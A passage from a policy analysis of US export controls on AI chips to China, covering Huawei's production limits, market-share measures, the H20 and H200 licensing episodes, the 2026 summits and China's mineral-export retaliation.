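Half the chips have slow memory, and another third depend on foreign parts that Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if China smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

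The second limit is manufacturing yield, the share of dies that come out of the factory in working order. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, because of export controls. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which adds cost and opportunities for error. Large dies suffer most. In the simplest model,

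yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that SMIC's process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre. Then about 26 percent of such dies would work. On a die of 4 square centimetres, the size Huawei chose for the newer Ascend 950, the figure would be 45 percent. Huawei gets more working chips this way, but each has less silicon to calculate with. The Ascend 950 has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

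A teardown of the 910C also found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese therefore came from foreign factories, and China was more dependent in early 2026 than the table suggests.

Huawei may close part of the gap. IFP wrote that Huawei planned no chip equal to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei has since said that its Ascend 960DT will arrive early, in the first quarter of that year. Volume matters more than the launch date, however. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as CXMT expands, and it expects Huawei's weaker chips to become the main constraint then. SMIC's circuits will remain about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic vertically, but this technique will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

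These forecasts assume that controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold. How easily China can replace American AI chips therefore depends partly on other American controls. A negotiator who traded away the limits on lithography machines would also shorten the time in which AI chips are worth bargaining over.

### Why market share is a poor guide

Market share forecasts, by contrast, suggest that China is becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, and that foreign suppliers' share will fall to 21 percent from 34 percent in 2025. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* cites these forecasts as a possible reason for Beijing's calm about the controls.

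Analysts disagree about how much of China's AI chip market Chinese suppliers hold. TrendForce's figures imply that they had about two thirds of it in 2025. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, cites figures from IDC, another research firm, that give Chinese suppliers 41 percent and Nvidia 55 percent of the roughly 4 million AI processor cards shipped in China that year. Technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June 2026 were spending 30 percent of their AI chip budgets on Chinese products and expected to spend 46 percent over the next year, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*. These sources measure different markets in different ways, so Chinese suppliers can have most of the market by one measure and a minority of spending by another.

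A count of chips also ignores how powerful they are. Suppose Chinese makers sell 80 chips and foreign makers sell 20. If the Chinese chips are T-Head's and the foreign ones are B200s, the Chinese makers supply only about 19 percent of the computing power. If the Chinese chips are Huawei's 910C and the foreign ones are H20s, they supply about 95 percent. A count of units can therefore overstate or understate China's progress, and it could have understated it while the H20 was the main legal import.

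The more important problem is that Chinese makers' share can rise because the market has shrunk. If they sold exactly as much as the year before and foreign sales halved, the foreign share would drop from 34 percent to about 20 percent, close to TrendForce's forecast, and Chinese customers would have fewer chips. Chinese output did grow in 2026, so lower foreign sales explain only part of the rise. In December 2025, when H200 sales looked likely, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) forecast that Chinese makers would take 50 percent of the domestic AI chip market in 2026. By August 2026, American officials were calling H200 shipments to China "trivial", and the missing chips had raised the Chinese share without adding any computing power.

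Sales figures for China also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company could buy only Huawei chips at home, train its best model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and appear in the statistics as fully self-reliant.

### Are chips still a chokepoint?

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because of smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the growing importance of spreading AI through the economy. It accepts that chips were a chokepoint when hardware almost entirely determined computing power, as in the Cold War, but it expects rivals today to get around any single point of control.

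The evidence on smuggling partly supports Chatham House, since the trade is large and grew between 2024 and 2025. But Chinese companies still complain of shortages. When the United States restricted remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of computing power could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the developer Zhipu was already late with its GLM-5.5 model, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of six months if it lost all overseas computing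 power. Some of this may be an excuse for delays with other causes. Still, if smuggled chips were an easy substitute, these companies would have had little reason to alarm their investors.

On algorithms, Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, which released a model that competed with the best American ones at a much lower price. The company claimed to have trained it for $6 million when American rivals were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. DeepSeek showed that clever engineering can make up for a good deal of missing hardware, but it has not shown that a Chinese company can do without American chips. It trained on Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that it still answered most of its users' requests on Western hardware. SemiAnalysis also found that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed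 the training of its next model.

Other developers depended on American hardware too. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that only two of the notable models developed solely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Huawei has expanded since, but Chinese developers still seem to depend on American chips. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, cited by ChinaTalk, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers bear traces of training on Blackwell chips, which the developers could only have rented or smuggled.

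Chatham House also mentions Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised American officials because controls had failed to prevent its 5G capability. The phone was an achievement for Chinese industry, but it is weak evidence about AI chips. A phone processor is much smaller and needs no high-bandwidth memory, so it avoids the two problems that hold back Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

The best argument for Chatham House's view is how well Chinese models perform. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, using an index that combines results from many tests, that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so this figure is a reasonable but inexact proxy for the gap between China and the United States. Other estimates are higher. IFP puts Chinese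 models about six and a half months behind, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for skill at cyber operations, as of October 2026. These gaps are small for a country that, by IFP's estimate, has a sixteenth of America's computing power for training.

Beijing may have reason to bargain for more computing power even if having only a sixteenth as much sets China back just half a year. One reason is that Chinese developers have kept up partly with American help. They had the rented and smuggled chips, and some also used distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model. Copying a method also takes fewer resources than discovering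 it. The four-month gap therefore reflects both leaky controls and an American frontier to follow, and it would probably be wider if the controls were tighter or China had no frontier to follow. A follower would also need much more computing power to take the lead than to stay close.

Test scores measure only the model, and a company also needs chips to serve its users, with more users requiring more chips. As Chatham House points out, Chinese policymakers care more about adoption than their American counterparts do. Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that China's AI industry concentrates on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because it lacks computing power and capital. But wide adoption raises the demand for chips. IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur project that computing power for AI in China will grow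 by 88 percent in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

But Chinese chips also come closest to replacing American ones in adoption. To answer a question, a model first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then produces the answer piece by piece, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chip can read from memory (its memory bandwidth). If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Morgan Stanley analysts likewise found Chinese chipmakers winning orders on the price of running models. Nvidia's better software gives it a further advantage in practice, and Huawei cannot yet make the 950DT in large numbers. But Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to be more plentiful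 by 2028, and China may then need American chips much less for everyday use than for training the most advanced models.

Lack of money also limits China's demand. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT 2026). Export controls explain some of that difference, because companies that cannot buy chips have less to spend money on. But China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Full access to Nvidia's products would therefore not bring Chinese companies level with American ones.

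### Slowing China and being paid to stop

There is good evidence that the controls slow China's AI development. Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, pay more for some of it, and delay models when they lose access to it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that the shortage forces them to choose between improving their models now and adapting to Chinese chips for the future. But there is much weaker evidence that China would make concessions to have the controls lifted.

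Xi Jinping often raised export controls in his talks with Biden, according to remarks by Chan in a South China Morning Post article that The Korea Times republished. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned them. Chan attributes this to China's growing confidence in its own chips. But the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US side had ruled out negotiating over controls related to national security, which would have given China little reason to ask for relief. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, offered another explanation, that neither side could acknowledge progress without appearing to make a concession at home. The summaries are therefore poor evidence that China would give up either a lot or a little to have the controls eased.

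Beijing's behaviour as a buyer is more telling. It capped purchases of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had cleared the chip for sale. It also plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the technology. In the short run these choices deprive Chinese companies of computing power and do little for Huawei's sales, because a memory shortage already keeps Huawei from meeting demand. Beijing must therefore see other benefits. One is that companies without Nvidia chips have to adapt their software to Chinese ones, which makes it easier to buy Chinese later. Another is protection from a supplier whose government could cut China off again. Phelix Lee, a Morningstar analyst quoted in the Business Times, thinks Beijing became aware of this danger through Nvidia's own arguments for selling to China.

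The value of relief, V in the worked example, is therefore the gain to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba minus whatever Beijing thinks it would lose by depending on American chips again. For a chip such as the H200, which Huawei hopes to match in 2027, the difference could be close to zero even while Chinese companies are desperate to buy. It might be larger for Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company expects to equal soon, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

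## What has the United States obtained by offering to relax the controls?

The United States has relaxed its chip controls on China twice since 2025, first for Nvidia's H20 and then for the more powerful H200. American officials said the H20 decision was part of a bargain over rare earths. They publicly asked nothing of Beijing in exchange for the H200, and neither government has announced a Chinese concession in return. The US government has probably received little more than $800 million from Nvidia's sales of the two chips, and Beijing has let in only a fraction of the H200s that Washington approved.

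### The H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Officials cited the security risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Duffy (2025), in *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales as it awaits guidelines*, put Nvidia's resulting first-quarter charges and lost revenue at around $7 billion.

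In July, three months after restricting both chips indefinitely, the administration said it would license them again, and two cabinet members connected the decision with the trade talks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had put the H20 into the trade deal along with rare earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London.

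These statements are the best evidence that an offer of AI chips has ever brought a Chinese concession, but they leave the H20's contribution unclear. China had promised to resume rare earth exports in June, a month before the H20's release, and Washington was already removing its controls on ethane and chip design software in exchange. The American negotiators may have promised the H20 in London and delivered it later, or Lutnick and Bessent may have used the trade talks to justify a decision made for another reason. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) credits Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, with persuading Trump to lift the ban. Both accounts could be true, since a president can lift a ban at a company's request and still present the decision to Beijing as a concession.

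Even if the H20 was a full part of the bargain, the exchange mostly returned the two sides to where they had been in March 2025. Washington lifted a three-month-old restriction, and China eased limits it had imposed in April in response to American tariffs. The United States was better off than in May, but no better off than before the dispute.

Some members of Congress thought the H20 was too good to sell. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the chip significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could then make, particularly in memory. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that he proposed a moving limit, set just ahead of what Chinese factories could produce, rather than a new ban. Such a limit would let American companies keep selling in China at modest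 risk, but the chips below it would be of little use in a negotiation, because Beijing has no reason to concede much for something its own industry nearly matches.

### The 15 percent payment

In August 2025 the administration set the price of the H20 licences at 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. The government did not put this in a rule that summer, and Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the lack of a rule was holding up sales. BIS had begun reviewing licences in late July and had granted some, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by the time of its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

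The payment also had an uncertain legal basis. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, although it permits user fees, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for considering or issuing a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says both provisions may be relevant but leaves the question open. If the payment is a charge on exports, the constitutional ban seems to apply, and if it is the price of a licence, the statutory ban does.

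There was very little revenue to share. Nvidia expected H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in the quarter to October 2025 if the obstacles went away, and the government's 15 percent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Actual H20 sales were about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's next earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million. In the previous quarter, one customer outside China had bought about $650 million of H20s.

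By then the Chinese government had turned against the chip. Observer wrote in August that the government had banned it, citing security risks, and that Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it. Chinese companies had bought the chip in very large numbers a year earlier, but when the United States offered it, their government discouraged them from buying it. The same thing happened with the H200, on a larger scale.

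### The H200 offer

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, about six weeks after he and Xi agreed to the truce at Busan. He named no Chinese concession, but wrote on social media that he had informed Xi, who had responded positively, and that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America" (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

BIS did not require the Chinese government to do anything in its January rule either. The conditions applied to companies, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them. Sellers had to keep within the cap of half their domestic sales and show that exports would not reduce the supply to American customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

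American officials gave reasons for the sale that had little to do with bargaining. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the aim as strengthening national security. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which they found performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The comparison makes Huawei's chips look better than they are, because its system needs 384 of them to match 72 of Nvidia's. But if officials believed it, they thought they were offering China something it could soon make itself.

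There may also have been a commercial motive. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the officials writing the export terms that he had met Trump, and said, "He wants this to go fast." Freedom Bunker is a weak source, and I would not rely much on the quotation alone, but pressure from Nvidia would explain why Washington set terms for the seller and none for Beijing.

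Only the timing suggests a trade with China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* notes that the change followed US-China trade negotiations. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Meeks is a political opponent of the president, and his remark does not identify anything Trump received.

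The 25 percent charge has a firmer legal form than the H20 payment. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to a customer abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. The testing requirement means it must, and the government collects the duty when it arrives, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that this may be a way to collect the 25 percent without breaking the ban on licence fees. An import tariff also avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form, although a challenger could argue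 that a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax.

### How many H200s reached China

Two weeks after the announcement, Nvidia had told Chinese customers it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials had held emergency meetings about the offer but had not approved any purchases. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many chips they needed and for what, and considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200 order. By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none of the chips had arrived.

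The scale of the American approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records under a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies had sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, AMD's equivalent, between December and May. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the approved chips had roughly the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

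Beijing was much less generous with its own approvals. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could receive a limited number of H200s to train models. According to CNA's account of that report, the total might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the same month that shipments had begun but were very few.

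Nvidia's accounts support what he said. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Nvidia said in its filing for that quarter, which Outlook India summarises, that restrictions on the Chinese side had kept it from completing all the sales that Washington had licensed. Sales were higher the next quarter, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That was about 2.2 percent of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October, a total reported in Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

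Nvidia has not published how many chips these figures represent, but the sales for the two quarters total at most $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would pay for about 110,000 chips, an eighth of the number BIS had approved.

| Stage | Chips | Share of chips requested |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 100% |
| Approved by BIS by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 26% |
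| Beijing's reported limit, July 2026 | under 200,000 | under 6% |
| Nvidia's deliveries to 25 October 2026, at an assumed $30,000 each | at most about 110,000 | about 3% |

The first two rows include AMD's chips and the last two do not, so the drop is somewhat less steep than it looks.

Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had already recorded all these chips as sales to China, its $3.3 billion in revenue would average only $5,500 a chip. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 on the mainland even before its price tripled, or about $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, buyers had obtained them through other channels, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

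The United States can have earned at most about $820 million from the tariff, a quarter of the $3.3 billion in revenue. The true figure may be lower, because customs officers assess a tariff on the value of the import, which can differ from the final price.

The approvals also carry security risks that have to be weighed against this income. They allowed Tencent to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000, which together make up 31 percent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former official, called that share "astonishing". One part of the government was licensing sales to companies that another part had warned against. Being on the list does not prove that a company would use the chips for military purposes, and all four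 have large civilian businesses.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. The licensing policy remained in force, but Nvidia, its main beneficiary, was no longer using it. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Huang had resigned a few days earlier, and Congress was closely scrutinizing the company's China business.

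### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At each meeting, Washington could have asked for something in exchange for chips, but there is no public sign that it did.

Trump took Huang to Beijing at the last minute in May, and Huang spoke briefly in front of both presidents at a session with American executives. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", and that letting in the H200 would be a "sovereign decision" for China, according to Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. BIS had by then approved nearly 880,000 chips. If Washington wanted something in return, it had granted the licences before saying what it wanted.

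The Americans expected other gains from that visit. ABC Color's *Greer dice que los semiconductores no se trataron durante la cumbre* (2026) reports that Greer expected China to buy tens of billions of dollars of farm goods a year for three years, and that Trump had spoken of sales of hundreds of Boeing aircraft. Greer also gave China a passing grade on rare earth licences, though he admitted they could be slow. None of these gains can be traced to the H200. China's promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year came from earlier talks, and Beijing had a separate reason to buy American goods, since it wanted the tariff truce to continue.

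At the September summit in Washington, Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, sat at the head table of the state dinner with the two presidents. Greer said the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". In principle, other controls could still be discussed, but BIS had presented the H200 decision as a national security measure, so it is hard to see which chip controls remained negotiable. China's foreign ministry listed eight results of the visit, including a dialogue on AI risks, but none concerned chips.

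The two governments did agree on other matters. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May and September meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce to January 2027. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary mentioned chips.

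### Why did so little come back?

The offer may have been worth little to Beijing, given the growing confidence in Chinese chips that Chan describes, but Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200. By the end of October an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times its price a year earlier, and shortages of computing power had led many Chinese AI services to ration access. The Chinese government also saw some value in the chip, or it would not have allowed any into the country.

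A better explanation is that Beijing limited the H200 to protect its own chip industry. This would explain why officials allowed the chip for training, where Chinese processors are weakest, but steered companies towards Chinese processors for inference, where they come closest to Nvidia's. The proposal to tie each purchase to an order for domestic chips had the same aim. Greer gave a similar account in May, saying that the Chinese were "very committed to domestic production" and sometimes saw American technology as a threat to their own growth.

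If the H200 was too weak to interest Beijing, Washington could offer a better chip and ask for more in return. If Beijing was protecting Huawei, it might impose the same quotas on a better chip, because that chip would threaten Huawei's sales even more. Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwell, but there is no public evidence that Chinese negotiators asked for it.

The remaining possibility is that the H200 offer helped to secure a period of calm and that neither side will admit it, for the domestic reasons that Triolo gives. There are signs of a wider understanding. Meeks complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. So Washington was holding back in several areas while China kept exporting rare earths, and the H200 offer may have been part of that restraint.

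But the truce came before the H200 offer, and both governments had other reasons to keep it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of a hidden bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truce had an 80 percent chance of lasting until November 2026 without any bargain over the H200, and a 90 percent chance with one. An observer who began with even odds and then saw the truce hold should put the probability of a bargain at

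0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent

which is hardly more than before. Only if the truce would probably have collapsed without the H200 would its survival reveal much.

The events of mid-November offer a further, imperfect test of whether access to the H200 was keeping relations calm. Within two days Washington restricted remote access and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200. If the chips had been keeping relations calm, Beijing should have reacted to losing them. China's commerce ministry did threaten countermeasures, but against the new American restrictions, and Xi still gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing's priority was to stop further controls. That suggests that China values American restraint more than the H200. However,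 a few days of cordial relations prove little, and Beijing had already been turning most of the chips away.

On the public record, the H200 decision was barely an offer to the Chinese government, though all three explanations treat it as one. Washington allowed American companies to sell the chips, taxed the sales and left Beijing to decide whether to buy. The episode is good evidence that China will not volunteer a concession for chips it can buy without bargaining. It is much weaker evidence about how China would respond to a conditional offer, in which BIS would, for example, release licences in batches as China approved rare earth exports for named American manufacturers. Washington has not tried a conditional offer, except possibly with the H20.

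Trump may already have made it harder to bargain with Blackwell chips. In a November interview, he suggested that the United States could allow their sale to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. By then the sale would harm the American lead less. But a Chinese government that expects to get the chips without making a concession has no reason to make one, except perhaps to get them two or three years sooner.

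## What happens when the United States tightens the controls?

Since late 2024, China has twice responded to new American technology controls by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. A truce in the autumn of 2025 suspended both sides' newest measures but left most of the older ones in force, including the American controls on AI chips. The United States tightened those controls again in November 2026. By 1 December, China had threatened countermeasures but had not reimposed its ban on mineral exports.

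### The minerals ban of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration extended its controls on chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and organisations to the Entity List. China replied the next day with a notice in two parts. The first prohibits exports of dual-use items (goods with civilian and military uses) to the American armed forces or for military purposes. The second bars in principle the export of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightens checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

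Most observers saw China's ban on critical mineral exports as retaliation for the chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If so, it failed at first, because the United States withdrew none of the controls and BIS issued two more chip rules in January 2025. But Biden's officials were about to leave office, and their successors would have to deal with any shortage, so the case is a poor test of how much leverage mineral export bans give China.

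### Rare earths and chip design software

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. A licence requirement is more flexible than a ban, because officials can slow shipments or speed them up without changing the rule. China's requirement also covered every destination, which made it harder for American companies to buy through a third country. In May, the resulting shortage of rare earth magnets led Ford to close a car plant in Chicago for a week.

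That month the two governments agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs, and China promised to suspend its retaliation. Chinese rare earth exports still moved slowly. In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip design software, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's circuits and check them before manufacture, so a Chinese designer without it would struggle to develop advanced products. In June China pledged in London to resume more regular rare earth exports, and in early July BIS lifted the licence requirement for the software.

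This is the clearest exchange of a US technology control for a concession since 2022. Washington imposed the control during a dispute, wanted a specific concession, and removed the control within weeks of China's pledge to provide it. But China had already made much the same promise in Geneva, so the control at most got Beijing to keep that promise. Washington also lifted its ethane controls in the same deal, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the software control contributed.

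It is also unclear which side had the leverage. China may equally well have used rare earths to make Washington lift the software controls. *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times, credits Beijing's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The position in July supports that reading, because the software controls were gone while China kept its licensing system and could slow shipments again whenever it liked. However, the United States also kept tariffs that it had not had in March.

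### The Affiliates Rule and the truce at Busan

The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. It is a better test because BIS wrote it to close a loophole rather than to have something to trade. Nine days later China announced much wider rare earth rules, adding five more elements and claiming authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule.

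Nine days is a short time to draft rules of this scope, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and may have used the Affiliates Rule as an occasion to issue them. Trump replied by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff and export controls on all critical software from 1 November.

Both sides then eased some trade restrictions at Busan on 30 October. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent. China suspended its October rules for a year and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It kept the licensing system from April and, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms, the ban on dual-use exports to the American military, so the truce did little for American arms manufacturers.

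| American measure | Chinese measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: wider chip controls | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | US controls stayed; China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| April 2025: tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths | Licensing stayed; China pledged more regular exports |
| May 2025: software and ethane controls | Pledge in London to resume exports | US lifted both controls |
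| September 2025: Affiliates Rule | October 2025: wider rare earth rules | Both suspended, now until 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026: remote access rule | Threat of countermeasures | Unresolved on 1 December 2026 |

At Busan, Washington gave up, at least temporarily, a security rule it had wanted for its own sake. That is stronger evidence of Chinese leverage than anything in the software episode. However, tariffs were part of the same deal, and Trump may have wanted a truce for reasons unrelated to minerals. China's success was also limited, since the truce left the AI chip controls unchanged. In each round, the two governments traded away recent measures much more readily than old ones.

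### Why mineral restrictions hurt

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium metal, though the survey gives no share. Its position in rare earths is strongest in refining, where it handles roughly 90 percent of the world total.

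These percentages are only a rough guide to leverage. The gallium figure leaves out recycled metal, so it somewhat overstates American dependence. A country that loses Chinese antimony can bid for the other 64 percent, but it has to outbid existing customers. Even a small shortage of an inexpensive material can be serious when a manufacturer cannot finish a product without it, as with the material for a car's magnets.

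New sources of gallium and rare earths take years to develop. Gallium is mainly a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so a new supplier needs an alumina refinery as well as equipment to extract the gallium. Separating rare earths takes a long chemical process because the elements are so alike. Private investors also face the risk that China will lift its restrictions and let prices fall, leaving a new plant unable to compete. Governments can reduce that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price, but they can do little to shorten construction.

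Stockpiles determine how soon a restriction hurts. A company with s months of stock that still receives a fraction k of its normal supply can keep working for

s / (1 − k)

months. With three months of stock and a tenth of its usual deliveries, it has 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 months. With two years of stock it has almost 27 months, enough time to look for other suppliers and perhaps to outlast the dispute.

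Such a stockpile would be cheap for some minerals. American companies use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year. At an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram, two years' supply would cost $40 million, about as much as 1,300 H200s. But the gallium would be hard to buy, since almost all new supply comes from China. American buyers can stockpile while Beijing suspends its ban, so every extension makes a later ban less harmful.

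Beijing can limit stockpiling by keeping rare earth shipments low. In November 2026 shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Beijing may be trying to prevent stockpiles, but slow licensing offices could also explain the low shipments.

### Which side's restrictions work faster, and which last longer?

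Mineral restrictions can stop a production line within weeks. A ban on selling AI chips works more slowly, because the chips already in China keep running. The ban mainly slows the growth of Chinese companies' computing power. This favours Beijing in a short confrontation, because American manufacturers would be asking their government for relief before Chinese AI companies had lost much.

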